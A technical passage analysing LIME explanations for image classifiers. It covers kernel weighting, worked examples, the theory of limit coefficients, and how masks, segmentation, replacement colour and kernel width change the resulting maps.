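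Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, which shrinks them without setting any to zero. With 1,000 masks and the default penalty, it shrinks them by only about 1%, so Garreau and Mardaoui ignore it in their analysis. The library sets K to 100,000, far above the number of superpixels in an ordinary image. The surrogate therefore has a coefficient for every superpixel, and the display step produces the short explanation that a user sees.

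### How local is the explanation?

The "local" in LIME's name refers to the weights, which should make the surrogate describe the classifier near the original image. In the library, the weight depends only on the share t of superpixels that the mask hides:

weight = exp( −(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2 × 0.25²) )

The extra 2 in the denominator means that the library's width of 0.25 equals a σ of about 0.35 in the paper's formula.

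| Share hidden | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.02 |

An image with half its superpixels hidden gets half the weight of the original. If each of 60 superpixels has an even chance of being hidden, about 95% of masks hide between 22 and 38 of them, and their weights range only from 0.72 down to 0.29. Fewer than one mask in 10,000 keeps at least three quarters of the superpixels. A default run of 1,000 masks will therefore probably include no lightly altered images, though the library does include the original as the first sample.

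The kernel can therefore do little to make the explanation local, because almost none of the library's samples are close to the original image. The 2016 paper's method first draws the number of visible superpixels at random, so about a quarter of its masks keep at least three quarters of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but they assumed a mixture of near and distant samples, which the library's sampling does not provide.

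Counting superpixels is also a crude way to measure distance. Suppose one of 60 superpixels is a sky that fills 40% of the photograph. Hiding only the sky gives the altered image a weight above 0.99, the same as hiding a tiny superpixel. According to the documentation of VisuaLIME, another implementation, this distance is only a rough approximation when the superpixels vary greatly in size. Euclidean distance between the images would take the sky's size into account, but it would also depend on the replacement colour.

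The effect of a kernel width depends on the distance measure used with it. An implementation by DEEL uses 150 masks, Euclidean distance and a width of 45 by default. Its documentation advises users to adapt the width to the size of their inputs, because otherwise all the weights may be close to zero. DIANNA, a toolkit built around the original library, has a default width of 25. Cosine distance between masks never exceeds 1, so at that width every masked image has a weight above 0.999 and the kernel has no practical effect.

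### Three superpixels worked by hand

Suppose a photograph of a bicycle is cut into three superpixels: the front wheel, the rear wheel and the background. The classifier gives "bicycle" a score of 1 if both wheels are visible and 0 otherwise. For simplicity, all eight possible masks have equal weight.

The best linear surrogate gives each wheel a coefficient of ½, the background 0, and has an intercept of −¼. Since the background makes no difference, four rows cover all eight masks:

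| Visible wheels | Classifier's score | Surrogate's prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Front only | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Rear only | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The local fidelity, R², is the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate reproduces. The squared errors add up to 8 × 0.0625 = 0.5. The classifier's scores have a mean of ¼, and their squared deviations from that mean add up to 1.5. R² is therefore 1 − 0.5/1.5 = ⅔.

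The explanation correctly singles out the two wheels, rates them equally and ignores the background, which are the things a user would check first. But the surrogate's score is off by 0.25 on every mask, including the one for the original photograph, and it predicts a negative score for an image without wheels.

The coefficient also doesn't measure the effect of removing a wheel from this photograph. *LIME* (2016), a blog post that accompanied the original paper, suggests otherwise with a text example. The classifier gave a message a probability of 0.57 for "atheism", and two of the message's words had coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. According to the post, removing both words brings the probability close to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. The same subtraction predicts a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the bicycle without its front wheel, but the actual score is 0.

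With unequal weights from the library's default kernel and no ridge penalty, the three coefficients become 0.77, 0.77 and 0.01, and the surrogate's prediction for the original image improves from 0.75 to 0.92. This apparent locality, which LIME is designed to provide, depends on there being only three superpixels. If the same two wheels appear among 60 superpixels, nearly all the masks hide about half of the superpixels, so the weights vary much less and each wheel's coefficient is about 0.51. The equal-weight calculation is therefore a good guide to what the library does with an ordinary photograph.

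### What the coefficients settle on

Because LIME draws its masks at random, the coefficients differ from run to run. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that they settle on fixed values as the number of masks grows, and they derived a formula for those values, which they call the limit explanation. It is complicated for a general kernel width but simple for a very wide kernel, where every mask has the same weight:

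β_j = 2 · ( E[f | region j shown] − E[f] )

E[f] is the classifier's average score over all masks, and the other term is its average over the masks that show region j. Each region is visible in half the masks, so the formula equals the average score with the region shown minus the average score with it hidden. For the bicycle's front wheel, the average score is ½ when it is visible and 0 when it is hidden, so the difference is ½, as before.

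A region's coefficient is thus an average over images in which about half of the other regions are also hidden. It doesn't measure what the region contributes in the intact photograph, and the classifier may behave quite differently on these partly hidden images than on the original. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) calls LIME's greyed-out images unrealistic and proposes LIME-G, a variant that differs only in filling the hidden regions with content from an image-generating model.

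The limit explanation is also linear in the classifier. If a score is the sum of two other scores, its explanation is the sum of their explanations. To answer "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", we can therefore subtract the shih-tzu map from the husky map, which explains the difference between the two scores, provided that both maps use the same superpixels and replacement image. Similarly, if a group of classifiers average their outputs, LIME's explanation of the group is the average of the individual explanations.

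### A shape cut into pieces

Garreau and Mardaoui then applied the theory to a simple detector for greyscale images. The detector outputs 1 if every pixel in a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. When the replacement colour is black, hiding any part of the shape makes the output 0.

If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0, which is exactly right. If it extends over p superpixels, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1) with a wide kernel. The bicycle is the case p = 2. The wide-kernel formula also gives the other columns of this table:

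| Superpixels containing the shape | Coefficient of each | Sum of coefficients | Surrogate's prediction for the original | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The rows differ only in how finely the image is cut into superpixels. The detector and the image are the same throughout, and the detector's output for the original is always 1. LIME has no requirement like LRP's conservation, so its coefficients don't have to add up to the score, and here their sum shrinks as the cut becomes finer. The Shapley value, which AttnLRP uses to split products, would give each of three superpixels ⅓, so the total would still be 1.

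The size of a piece doesn't matter either. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that the coefficient halves even if only a tiny part of the shape crosses into a second superpixel. If quickshift draws a boundary one pixel further left, a region's coefficient can therefore drop from 1 to ½, with the other ½ going to a neighbour that is almost entirely background.

When a shape is split into many pieces, few masks show all of it. With eight pieces, the whole shape is visible in one mask out of 256, or about four in a default run, and each piece has a coefficient of only 0.008. Unlike this detector, real classifiers usually give some probability to a partly visible object. But LIME works poorly when a classifier recognises an object only as a whole, and a finer segmentation makes the problem worse.

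In a small test of the theory, Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME five times on a handwritten digit from MNIST, using 1,000 masks and replacing hidden superpixels with black. They tested shapes that fell in different numbers of superpixels. The coefficients clustered around the predicted values, even though the test used the ordinary ridge penalty.

### What the replacement image hides

For a linear classifier with a weight λ_u for each pixel value x_u, the limit explanation is exact:

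β_j = Σ λ_u · ( x_u − r_u ), summed over the pixels u in superpixel j

where r_u is the value of that pixel in the replacement image. The kernel width has dropped out, so every width gives the same answer. The intercept is the classifier's score for the replacement image, and adding all the coefficients to it gives the score for the original. In this case, then, the surrogate matches the classifier at the image it is meant to explain.

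With black replacement, r_u is 0 and the coefficient is the sum of gradient × input over the superpixel. A superpixel whose pixels are all 0 therefore has a coefficient of zero, however large its weights are, just as it would receive zero relevance under LRP's basic rule. Garreau and Mardaoui demonstrated this on an MNIST digit with a classifier whose weights increased towards the lower right corner. One superpixel in that area contained only zeros, and its coefficient was zero in all five runs. The blank pixels that counted as evidence for an open-topped "4" would likewise contribute nothing to the coefficients with black replacement.

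Mean-colour replacement, the library's default, can reverse the sign of a superpixel's coefficient. For example, a superpixel of two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.8 and weights 3 and 1 contributes 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 to the score, and black replacement gives it that coefficient. Mean-colour replacement sets both pixels to 0.7 and gives a coefficient of 3 × (−0.1) + 1 × 0.1 = −0.2, so the region appears to be weak evidence against the class.

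Neither number is wrong. The first measures what the region adds compared with black, and the second what it adds compared with a flat patch of its own colour. But quickshift deliberately groups pixels of similar colour, so a superpixel often looks much like its own mean, and replacing it may change very little. Garreau and Mardaoui warn that such a region can get a coefficient near zero even if it is important to the prediction. For instance, the bag-of-words model that seemed to count blue sky towards "airplane" would probably still see blue sky after the library had "hidden" it. ("Hidden" here means only that the sky lost its texture.)

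The shape detector has a similar problem. If part of the shape lies in a superpixel whose mean brightness is above the threshold, the detector stays on when LIME hides that superpixel. With a wide kernel, the superpixel's coefficient is zero, although blacking it out would switch the detector off.

LIME-G fills the hidden regions with generated content, which avoids flat patches but again changes what each region is compared with. If the generator replaces a piece of sky with more sky, the coefficient measures only the effect of that piece relative to a plausible substitute. To find out whether the classifier relies on sky, a user would need a replacement without sky.

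### How many masks does the theory require?

Garreau and Mardaoui's theorem includes a number of masks that is enough to bring the coefficients close to their limit. For a classifier whose output is a probability, the main part of the requirement is

n ≥ 2²¹ · d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²

where d is the number of superpixels, ν the kernel width, ε the permitted error over all the coefficients together, and η the permitted chance of exceeding it. The result applies to the fit without a ridge penalty.

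With 60 superpixels, the default width of 0.25, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the formula requires about 3 × 10⁴⁹ masks, but only 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, different masks exist. Most of the excess comes from the factor e^(4/ν²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width. The factor d⁷ is about 3 × 10¹².

Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the guarantee is poor when there are many superpixels or the kernel is narrow, and they doubt that the same kind of proof could improve it much. The theorem is useful because it shows that a limit exists, so one can study LIME without the sampling noise, but it doesn't help in choosing a number of masks.

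Ordinary regression theory gives a more realistic estimate of the noise. In the bicycle example, 1,000 equally weighted masks would leave a typical error of about 0.016 in each coefficient. This is small compared with the wheels' coefficients of ½, but large enough to change the ranking of regions whose true coefficients are close together. How much the maps change in practice depends on the classifier and the other settings.

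### The link to integrated gradients

A deep network is not linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui approximate its LIME coefficients by replacing it with a linear function and applying the formula for linear classifiers. They build this function with integrated gradients, multiplying each pixel's change from the replacement image to the original by the score's average slope with respect to that pixel along the way. Adding up these products within each superpixel gives the approximate coefficients. They use the average slope rather than the slope at the original image because the score may already have levelled off there.

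Averaging the slope matters for the curve f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), on which gradient × input gave 0.034 at x = 1. The average slope between 0 and 1 is 0.993 and the input changes by 1, so integrated gradients assigns the input 0.993. If the input were a single superpixel and the replacement value 0, LIME would compare f(1) with f(0) and also get 0.993.

To see how far this agreement extends, Garreau and Mardaoui compared the two methods on 1,000 small CIFAR-10 photographs and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They listed the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients from each method, then divided the number of superpixels on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap is 1 if the lists are identical and would be about 0.05 if each list were chosen at random from 60 superpixels.

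| Network | Images | Overlap of the top five | Overlap of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.36 |

For the simplest network, the two methods choose nearly the same regions, but that network was only 35% accurate, so it doesn't represent the classifiers people want to explain very well. An overlap of 0.35 for InceptionV3 means roughly two or three of the five regions are the same, which is well above chance, but the two explanations still differ noticeably. Garreau and Mardaoui report that the regions tend to be close together even when they differ. The drop in overlap between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks may also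 be partly due to the images and their segmentation, which changed along with the networks.

The values agree less well than the rankings, partly because integrated gradients and LIME use different images. Integrated gradients passes through images in which everything is equally faint, while LIME's images have some regions intact and others missing, and a network may respond differently to the two kinds. For example, suppose the score is the product of three brightness levels, all equal to 1 in the original and 0 in the replacement. Integrated gradients gives each input ⅓, so that the three add up to the full score, while LIME gives each ¼.

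The link also requires a classifier with useful slopes. A random forest's output changes in sudden steps and is flat everywhere else, so its integrated gradients are zero for every pixel, while LIME still works. Where slopes are available, the approximation takes far fewer runs of the network than LIME. But Garreau and Mardaoui compared it only with LIME and did not test whether the regions either method picked out were the ones that mattered to the network's output.

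### What a linear surrogate cannot express

A linear surrogate adds up separate effects, so it cannot represent a region whose effect depends on another region. Consider three bicycle classifiers that all give the original photograph a score of 1, again with equal weights for all masks:

| The score is 1 if | Front wheel | Rear wheel | Intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wheels are visible | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.67 |
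| At least one wheel is visible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Both wheels or neither are visible | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first two classifiers have identical maps and the same R², but when a wheel disappears, the first no longer detects a bicycle and the second's output doesn't change. Their LIME explanations differ only in the intercept, which LIME's usual display leaves out. The third classifier is contrived, but it depends entirely on the wheels, and LIME gives both of them zero weight.

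The second row does show an advantage over hiding one region at a time. Removing either wheel alone leaves that classifier's score at 1, so a one-at-a-time test would find that neither wheel matters. Ribeiro and colleagues observed the same effect with classifiers of book and DVD reviews. They limited each classifier to at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words a correct explanation should contain. A method that removed words one by one did much worse on decision trees than on a linear classifier, because removing a single word often changed nothing. LIME found more than 90% of the right words for both. This is good evidence that the general approach works, though superpixels, unlike words, are not ready-made units, and it is not obvious what the absence of one means.

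A decision tree could serve as the surrogate and describe the wheels exactly, by checking whether the front wheel is visible and whether the rear wheel is. The definition of LIME allows trees, but the paper and the library concentrate on linear models. A linear model could also include a term for every pair of superpixels. With 60 superpixels there are 1,770 pairs, more than the 1,000 masks in a default run, so the fit would need many more masks or strict limits on which pairs to include.

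Surrogates based on superpixels cannot capture some properties of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone belongs to the whole picture, so with mean-colour replacement every masked image would still be sepia and the score would hardly change. A coefficient also doesn't show which feature of a region mattered. A highlighted superpixel on a cat's ear could reflect the ear's outline, fur or colour.

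Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits, so that users can see when a linear explanation is inadequate. The LIME library calculates both R² and the surrogate's prediction for the original image. R² would reveal the poor fit for the third bicycle classifier, and it would fall to 0.16 for a shape in five pieces. R² needs careful interpretation, though, because any regression fits some of the noise in its data. If the classifier's outputs were completely random, a fit with 60 superpixels would have an average R² of about 0.06 with 1,000 equally weighted masks and about 0.40 with 150.

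## How much do LIME's settings change its explanations?

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs with identical settings can give different maps of the same image. Every other setting also changes the map, some far more than the random masks do. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, made the first systematic study of how much attribution maps depend on such settings. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four of their classifiers labelled correctly. The classifiers were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a "robust" version of each, trained to withstand small deliberate changes to the pixels.

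### The random seed, and what averages hide

LIME randomly chooses which superpixels each mask hides, and the random seed is the number that fixes these choices. Bansal and colleagues cut each photograph into 50 superpixels and compared the map from one seed with the maps from four others. The average SSIM, which is 1 for identical maps, was 0.56 for ResNet-50 and 0.59 for GoogLeNet. It was higher for the robust versions of these networks, at 0.67 and 0.71, but they did not consistently score better on other similarity measures. Maps built from the same superpixels share outlines, which can make them look more alike than their coefficients are.

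Ribeiro and colleagues had expected LIME to be fairly robust to sampling noise. For individual photographs, these results point the other way.

The noise also affects a map's test scores. For ResNet-50, the insertion score averaged 0.72, and a single image's score typically varied by 0.04 from seed to seed. The localisation error averaged 0.30 but varied much more, typically by 0.16 per image. This measure draws a box around the brightest part of the map and usually counts an error if the box overlaps too little with the object. If each map simply hits or misses, a spread that large over five seeds means the outcome changed for roughly a third of the photographs.

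Dataset averages barely show how much the seed affects individual images, because some scores rise, others fall, and the changes mostly cancel. If the changes are independent, averaging over 1,735 images divides their spread by the square root of 1,735, or about 42, so a spread of 0.04 per image becomes about 0.001 in the average.

The same cancellation affects the study's comparison between the number of superpixels and the seed. Changing the number of superpixels spread the insertion score 130.5 times as widely as changing the seed did, but Bansal and colleagues calculated both spreads from dataset averages. Changing the number of superpixels can move most images' scores in the same direction, so less of its effect cancels. Undoing the division by 42 gives a ratio of about 3 for a single image, assuming that seed noise is independent between images and that the number of superpixels shifts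 every image's score by the same amount. The number of superpixels still matters more than the seed, but both matter to someone reading a single map.

### The number of masks

Using more masks reduces the noise, but halving the error takes about four times as many. Bansal and colleagues found that maps made with 500 masks still differed from those made with 1,000.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, measured how LIME's settings affect the quality of its explanations, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks. Each image was divided into about 49 regions. They removed pixels in order of importance, once starting with the least important and once with the most important. Their score is the average class probability in the first run minus the average in the second, so higher is better.

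| Masks | Score of LIME's regression |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6.8% |
| 400 | 24.1% |
| 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8% |

Nearly all the improvement came within the first 400 masks. The result with 50 was poor because a linear surrogate for 49 regions has 49 coefficients and an intercept, so 50 masks are just enough for it to reproduce every output exactly, including the noise. With the same 50 masks, averaging the classifier's outputs over the images where a given region was visible scored 16.0%. Hiding one region at a time, which also takes about 50 images, scored 13.3%.

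Pihlgren and Främling also tried masks that hide either very few regions or nearly all of them. With 400 such masks, the regression scored 15.6%, compared with 24.1% for ordinary random masks. Hiding about half the image, as the library does, therefore scored higher, although it makes the explanations less local. This may be partly due to the test, which removes large parts of the image and so favours maps that predict the classifier's behaviour on badly damaged pictures.

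These are also dataset averages, so the small gain beyond 400 masks does not mean that 400 are enough to make one image's map repeatable.

### The number of superpixels

Dividing an image into more superpixels gives the regression more coefficients to estimate and splits objects into more pieces. It also makes the random masks more alike in the share of superpixels they hide. With 50 superpixels, about 95% of masks hide between 36% and 64% of them. With 200, the range is 43% to 57%.

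If a classifier gives nearly the same output for every image that is about half hidden, the surrogate has almost no variation to explain. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* with a photograph that ResNet-50 classified as a hyena with a probability of 99.46%. With 50 superpixels, the map picked out a few important regions. As the number rose to 100, 150 and 200, the classifier's outputs varied less, the coefficients shrank and the map became more uniform.

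Rashid and colleagues then explained 150 ImageNet photographs at each of the four sizes, running LIME ten times with 1,000 masks. For some photographs, the classifier gave almost every masked image a probability near zero for the class being explained, and the resulting maps highlighted no particular region. A user can check for this by plotting the classifier's outputs before looking at the map.

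The number of superpixels is hard to control with quickshift. For the hyena, Rashid and colleagues had to reduce the maximum link length from 8.7 to 3.6 to get 200 superpixels instead of 50, and they searched for a separate value for every photograph. A fixed quickshift setting therefore gives coarser explanations for some images than for others.

### The segmentation method

The segmentation also determines which pixels must share a coefficient. If a small but decisive mark falls in the same superpixel as a large piece of background, LIME cannot separate their effects. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) point out in *LIMEcraft* that this happens easily with overlapping objects and in medical images, where neighbouring organs may have nearly the same brightness. Noise in the image can also move the boundaries, so two photographs that look the same to a person may be divided into different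 regions.

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared four segmentation methods on microscope images of blood cells. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise cells infected with malaria, and it reached 96.4% accuracy on test images. For 85 correctly classified infected cells, each with a single visible sign of the parasite, they compared LIME's top superpixel with an area marked by hand. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one.

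| Segmentation | How it forms regions | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, standard settings | Links pixels to denser neighbours | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | Merges pixels across weak edges | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | As above | 0.89 |
| SLIC | Clusters pixels by colour and position | 0.96 |
| Compact watershed | Grows regions of similar size from seed points | 0.98 |

Tuning quickshift alone raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.89, a larger gain than the difference between tuned quickshift and any other method. But the table is weak evidence about which method explains the classifier best, because Schallner and colleagues tuned the methods to maximise this overlap, and agreement with human markings measures plausibility. The highest values are also surprising, because an overlap of 0.98 would mean that a superpixel matched a hand-drawn area almost pixel for pixel, and the standard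 deviation across the 85 images was only 0.006. If the calculation counted background pixels outside both areas as agreement, small superpixels would score well almost automatically.

Schallner and colleagues expect compact watershed's small, even regions to do worse where the important features are large and irregular, so they do not recommend it for everything.

Pihlgren and Främling compared LIME's settings without using human markings. With LIME's regression, SLIC segmentation scored 17.4% and a 7-by-7 grid scored 15.0%, averaged over all their sampling schemes. Replacing the regression with any of three other formulas for calculating importance changed the SLIC score by at most 0.6 points. Spreading each region's coefficient smoothly across its borders raised SLIC to 18.2% and the grid to 16.8%. When researchers compare LIME with a rival method but use different segmentations, their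 results may therefore mainly reflect the difference in segmentation.

### Scanned documents: when the measures disagree

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues found in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (September 2026) that a grid did better than superpixels on scanned documents. They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale pages in 16 categories, and explained its answers for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and were often confused by the classifier. They hid regions by turning them black and varied the number of masks from 100 to 8,000.

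They compared quickshift and SLIC with segmentations designed for pages. Text-recognition software drew a box around each piece of text. One version used only these boxes as regions, and another added a grid covering the rest of the page. A third ignored the text and used a plain 4-by-4 grid. Agreement in the table below is the average rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page.

| Regions | Agreement | R² | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
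|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4×4 grid only | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Boxes and 20×10 grid | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
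| Boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the better results to regions that follow the structure of a page, but the number of regions seems to matter more for repeatability. The plain grid of 16 squares gave the highest agreement, even though its squares don't follow the text. Adding finer grids to the text boxes steadily lowered agreement, until it fell below SLIC's. Agreement also rose with the number of masks, and pages with fewer regions needed fewer masks to reach a high value. The insertion and deletion results give stronger support for following the text, since the text boxes alone did best on both.

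Quickshift had the second-best deletion score but the worst insertion score, which shows that a single measure can be misleading. If a few black patches anywhere on the page make the classifier lose confidence, both scores will be low however the regions are ranked. A random ranking would get the same score on both tests on average, because both would show the classifier randomly chosen sets of regions. Quickshift's two scores differ by less than 0.01, so its ranking was probably little better than chance.

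R² also conflicts with the other measures. Quickshift had a higher R² than SLIC, although its maps were much less repeatable. From the 10-by-10 grid to the 30-by-10 grid, R² rose while agreement and insertion fell. This may be partly because a surrogate with more coefficients can fit more of the noise.

The oddest row treats the rest of the page as a single extra region. It has the highest R² in the table and fairly high agreement, but its insertion score is 0.18 below its deletion score, which is worse than a random order would do. It seems to differ from the boxes-only version only in letting LIME black out the blank part of the page. This lowered insertion from 0.76 to 0.18, but it also changed the fully masked page on which the tests start or end, so the two rows are not directly comparable.

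The segmentation also affected what a person could learn from the maps. Many pages in RVL-CDIP carry printed identification codes that differ by category, and earlier research found that classifiers use them as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15. Its average rank on the other 10 was about 39, so an analyst who used only SLIC would have overlooked the shortcut there. They attribute the low ranks to superpixels that merge the small code with its surroundings. Because they chose the 15 pages by the text-box result, the comparison could not show cases where SLIC found a code that the text boxes missed.

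On this evidence, the best segmentation depends on the type of image. SLIC beat a grid on photographs, but on documents a coarser grid beat SLIC on every measure except deletion.

### The replacement image

Mean-colour replacement can leave much of an image recognisable. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) describe a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When they replaced all the superpixels except one with their mean colours, the probability was still 77%, compared with 9% when they used black. Superpixels tend to follow the edges of objects, so filling them with their mean colours keeps many of the outlines.

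Sokol and Flach tested eight ways of replacing the colours in hidden segments, using images divided into 5 to 40 segments. White, black, four other fixed colours and a random colour for each segment all reduced the original prediction by similar amounts. The mean colour reduced it less, and the gap widened as the segments became smaller and more uniform, because the mean colour then hides less. The effect of the replacement colour therefore depends on the number of segments. Sokol and Flach advise against using the mean colour.

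Filling hidden superpixels with a fixed colour causes a different problem, because the masked image may look like something else. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* examined 100,000 images made by greying out superpixels in 200 photographs. For about 20.5% of them, the classifier's top answer was jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). In one example, greying out the background behind a freight car lowered the car's probability from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car remained visible.

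Images with grey patches also make LIME less repeatable. When the patches push nearly every probability towards zero, a few chance exceptions determine the coefficients. In the paper's example, a photograph of a kuvasz (a white dog), the map changed completely from one random seed to another. When the hidden regions were filled with generated content instead, the probability usually stayed high unless the dog's eye was missing, and the map marked the eye with every seed.

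Across 1,000 photographs and five seeds, filling hidden superpixels with generated content gave more consistent maps on average than filling them with grey. The advantage was about three times as large with 150 superpixels as with 50. Grey still gave more consistent maps for most birds and medium-sized objects, while generated content did better on scenes, close-ups and very small objects.

### Kernel width and distance

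A narrow kernel gives more weight to masks that hide little, so the surrogate should describe the classifier's behavior closer to the original image, but fewer masks then have much influence on the fit. Kopper illustrates this trade-off with tabular data in *LIME and Neighborhood*. For one point on a wavy curve, a kernel width of 0.08 gave a slope of −4.5, which matched the curve near that point. A width of 2 reversed the sign, giving a slope of +0.64, close to the overall trend.

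When Kopper made the kernel very narrow, the coefficients varied greatly between runs. In one simulation, only widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 gave coefficients that were both stable and close to the true local slope. This range narrowed as the function became more complicated. Kopper suggests using the narrowest kernel that still gives stable coefficients, but finds no straightforward way to identify it for a particular case.

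For images the room for adjustment is even smaller, because the library rarely draws a mask close to the original. Its weighting formula shows what happens to 1,000 random masks of an image with 60 superpixels:

| Kernel width | Weight of a mask that hides half | Number of equally weighted masks that would be as informative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (default) | 0.50 | About 950 |
| 0.10 | 0.014 | About 380 |
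| 0.05 | 0.00000004 | Roughly 10 |

Widening the kernel beyond 0.25 changes little, because the masks' weights are already similar at that width. At a width of 0.05, LIME would have to estimate 60 coefficients from about ten masks. The default ridge penalty, negligible at 0.25, would then shrink the coefficients almost to zero, so a user who narrows the kernel to get a more local explanation may get a blank map.

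The width also has to suit the distance measure, and the exact formula matters even when both are fixed. Suppose the width is 1 and the distance is the Euclidean distance between masks, which is the square root of the number of hidden superpixels. The formula in the 2016 paper squares the distance, so a mask that hides 25 superpixels has about 148 times the weight of one that hides 30. Telnoff and colleagues used the same distance and width, but their printed formula does not square the distance, so the first mask has only about 1.6 times the weight of the second.

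### The number of regions shown

Rashid and colleagues note that LIME gives no guidance on how many superpixels to display. Suppose the largest coefficients are 0.30, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10. Showing only the top superpixel suggests that the classifier relied on a single region, while showing all four makes the evidence look spread out. If the sampling error is about 0.02, another run could easily reorder the last three, so a display of two superpixels might show a different second one even though the coefficients had barely changed.

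The usual display also highlights every selected region equally, so the top five of 60 regions with nearly equal coefficients look the same as five regions that dominate the score. A heatmap of all the coefficients avoids this if it uses a fixed colour scale. If the software rescales each map to its own largest value, weak and strong explanations again look alike.

*Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) tested ten limits on the number of image regions, between 10 and 500, and reports that the choice significantly affected how well the explanations worked on sonar images. The explanations were compared by eye, and some of the comparisons used only 100 masks. With a limit of 500 regions, LIME may have to estimate more coefficients than it has masks, in which case the ridge penalty largely determines the result.

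### Different software, different defaults

Many users never choose these settings, because the software does it for them. The documentation for DIANNA's *lime_image* lists 5,000 masks and ten regions as defaults. The original library and DEEL's version differ from it and from each other:

| Software | Masks | Distance | Kernel width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original library | 1,000 | Cosine | 0.25 |
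| DIANNA | 5,000 | Cosine | 25 |
| DEEL | 150 | Euclidean | 45 |

With 60 superpixels and all else equal, ordinary regression theory predicts that coefficients from 150 masks will be about seven times as noisy as those from 5,000.

Research papers also use different versions of LIME. Pihlgren and Främling's version had no kernel, and Telnoff and colleagues left out the ridge penalty. Bansal and colleagues segmented images with SLIC, while Rashid and colleagues used quickshift. All of these fit the general definition of LIME, but a result for one may not hold for another.

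### No correct map to tune against

Developers can tune a classifier by comparing its answers with known labels. For an explanation of a real classifier there is usually no such answer key, because nobody knows in advance which regions the classifier relied on. If they did, they would hardly need LIME. Users therefore have to tune against substitutes, and each of these can reward a bad explanation:

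- **Agreement between runs** favours coarse regions. Treating the whole image as one superpixel would give perfectly repeatable rankings and explain nothing.
- **R²** can favour a very narrow kernel, as Kopper warns, since a surrogate that only has to match the original image will fit it almost perfectly.
- **Overlap with human markings** favours maps that look right, even when the classifier relies on something else.
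- **Deletion and insertion tests** depend on the replacement image. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) finds that scores in such tests fall partly because the altered images are unnatural, and not only because they have lost information.

Combining the measures would not show which segmentation is best, because they ranked the segmentations differently in the document study. Researchers can tune LIME on artificial classifiers whose decision rules they know, but the best settings for those may not be the best for a network trained on photographs.

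The number of masks is the only setting with a clearly better direction, because using more masks always brings the map closer to its limit on average. The other settings determine what that limit is. With enough masks, replacing hidden regions with black or with the mean colour would each give a repeatable map of the same photograph, but the two maps could still show different regions as important.

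## Can LIME be made stable?

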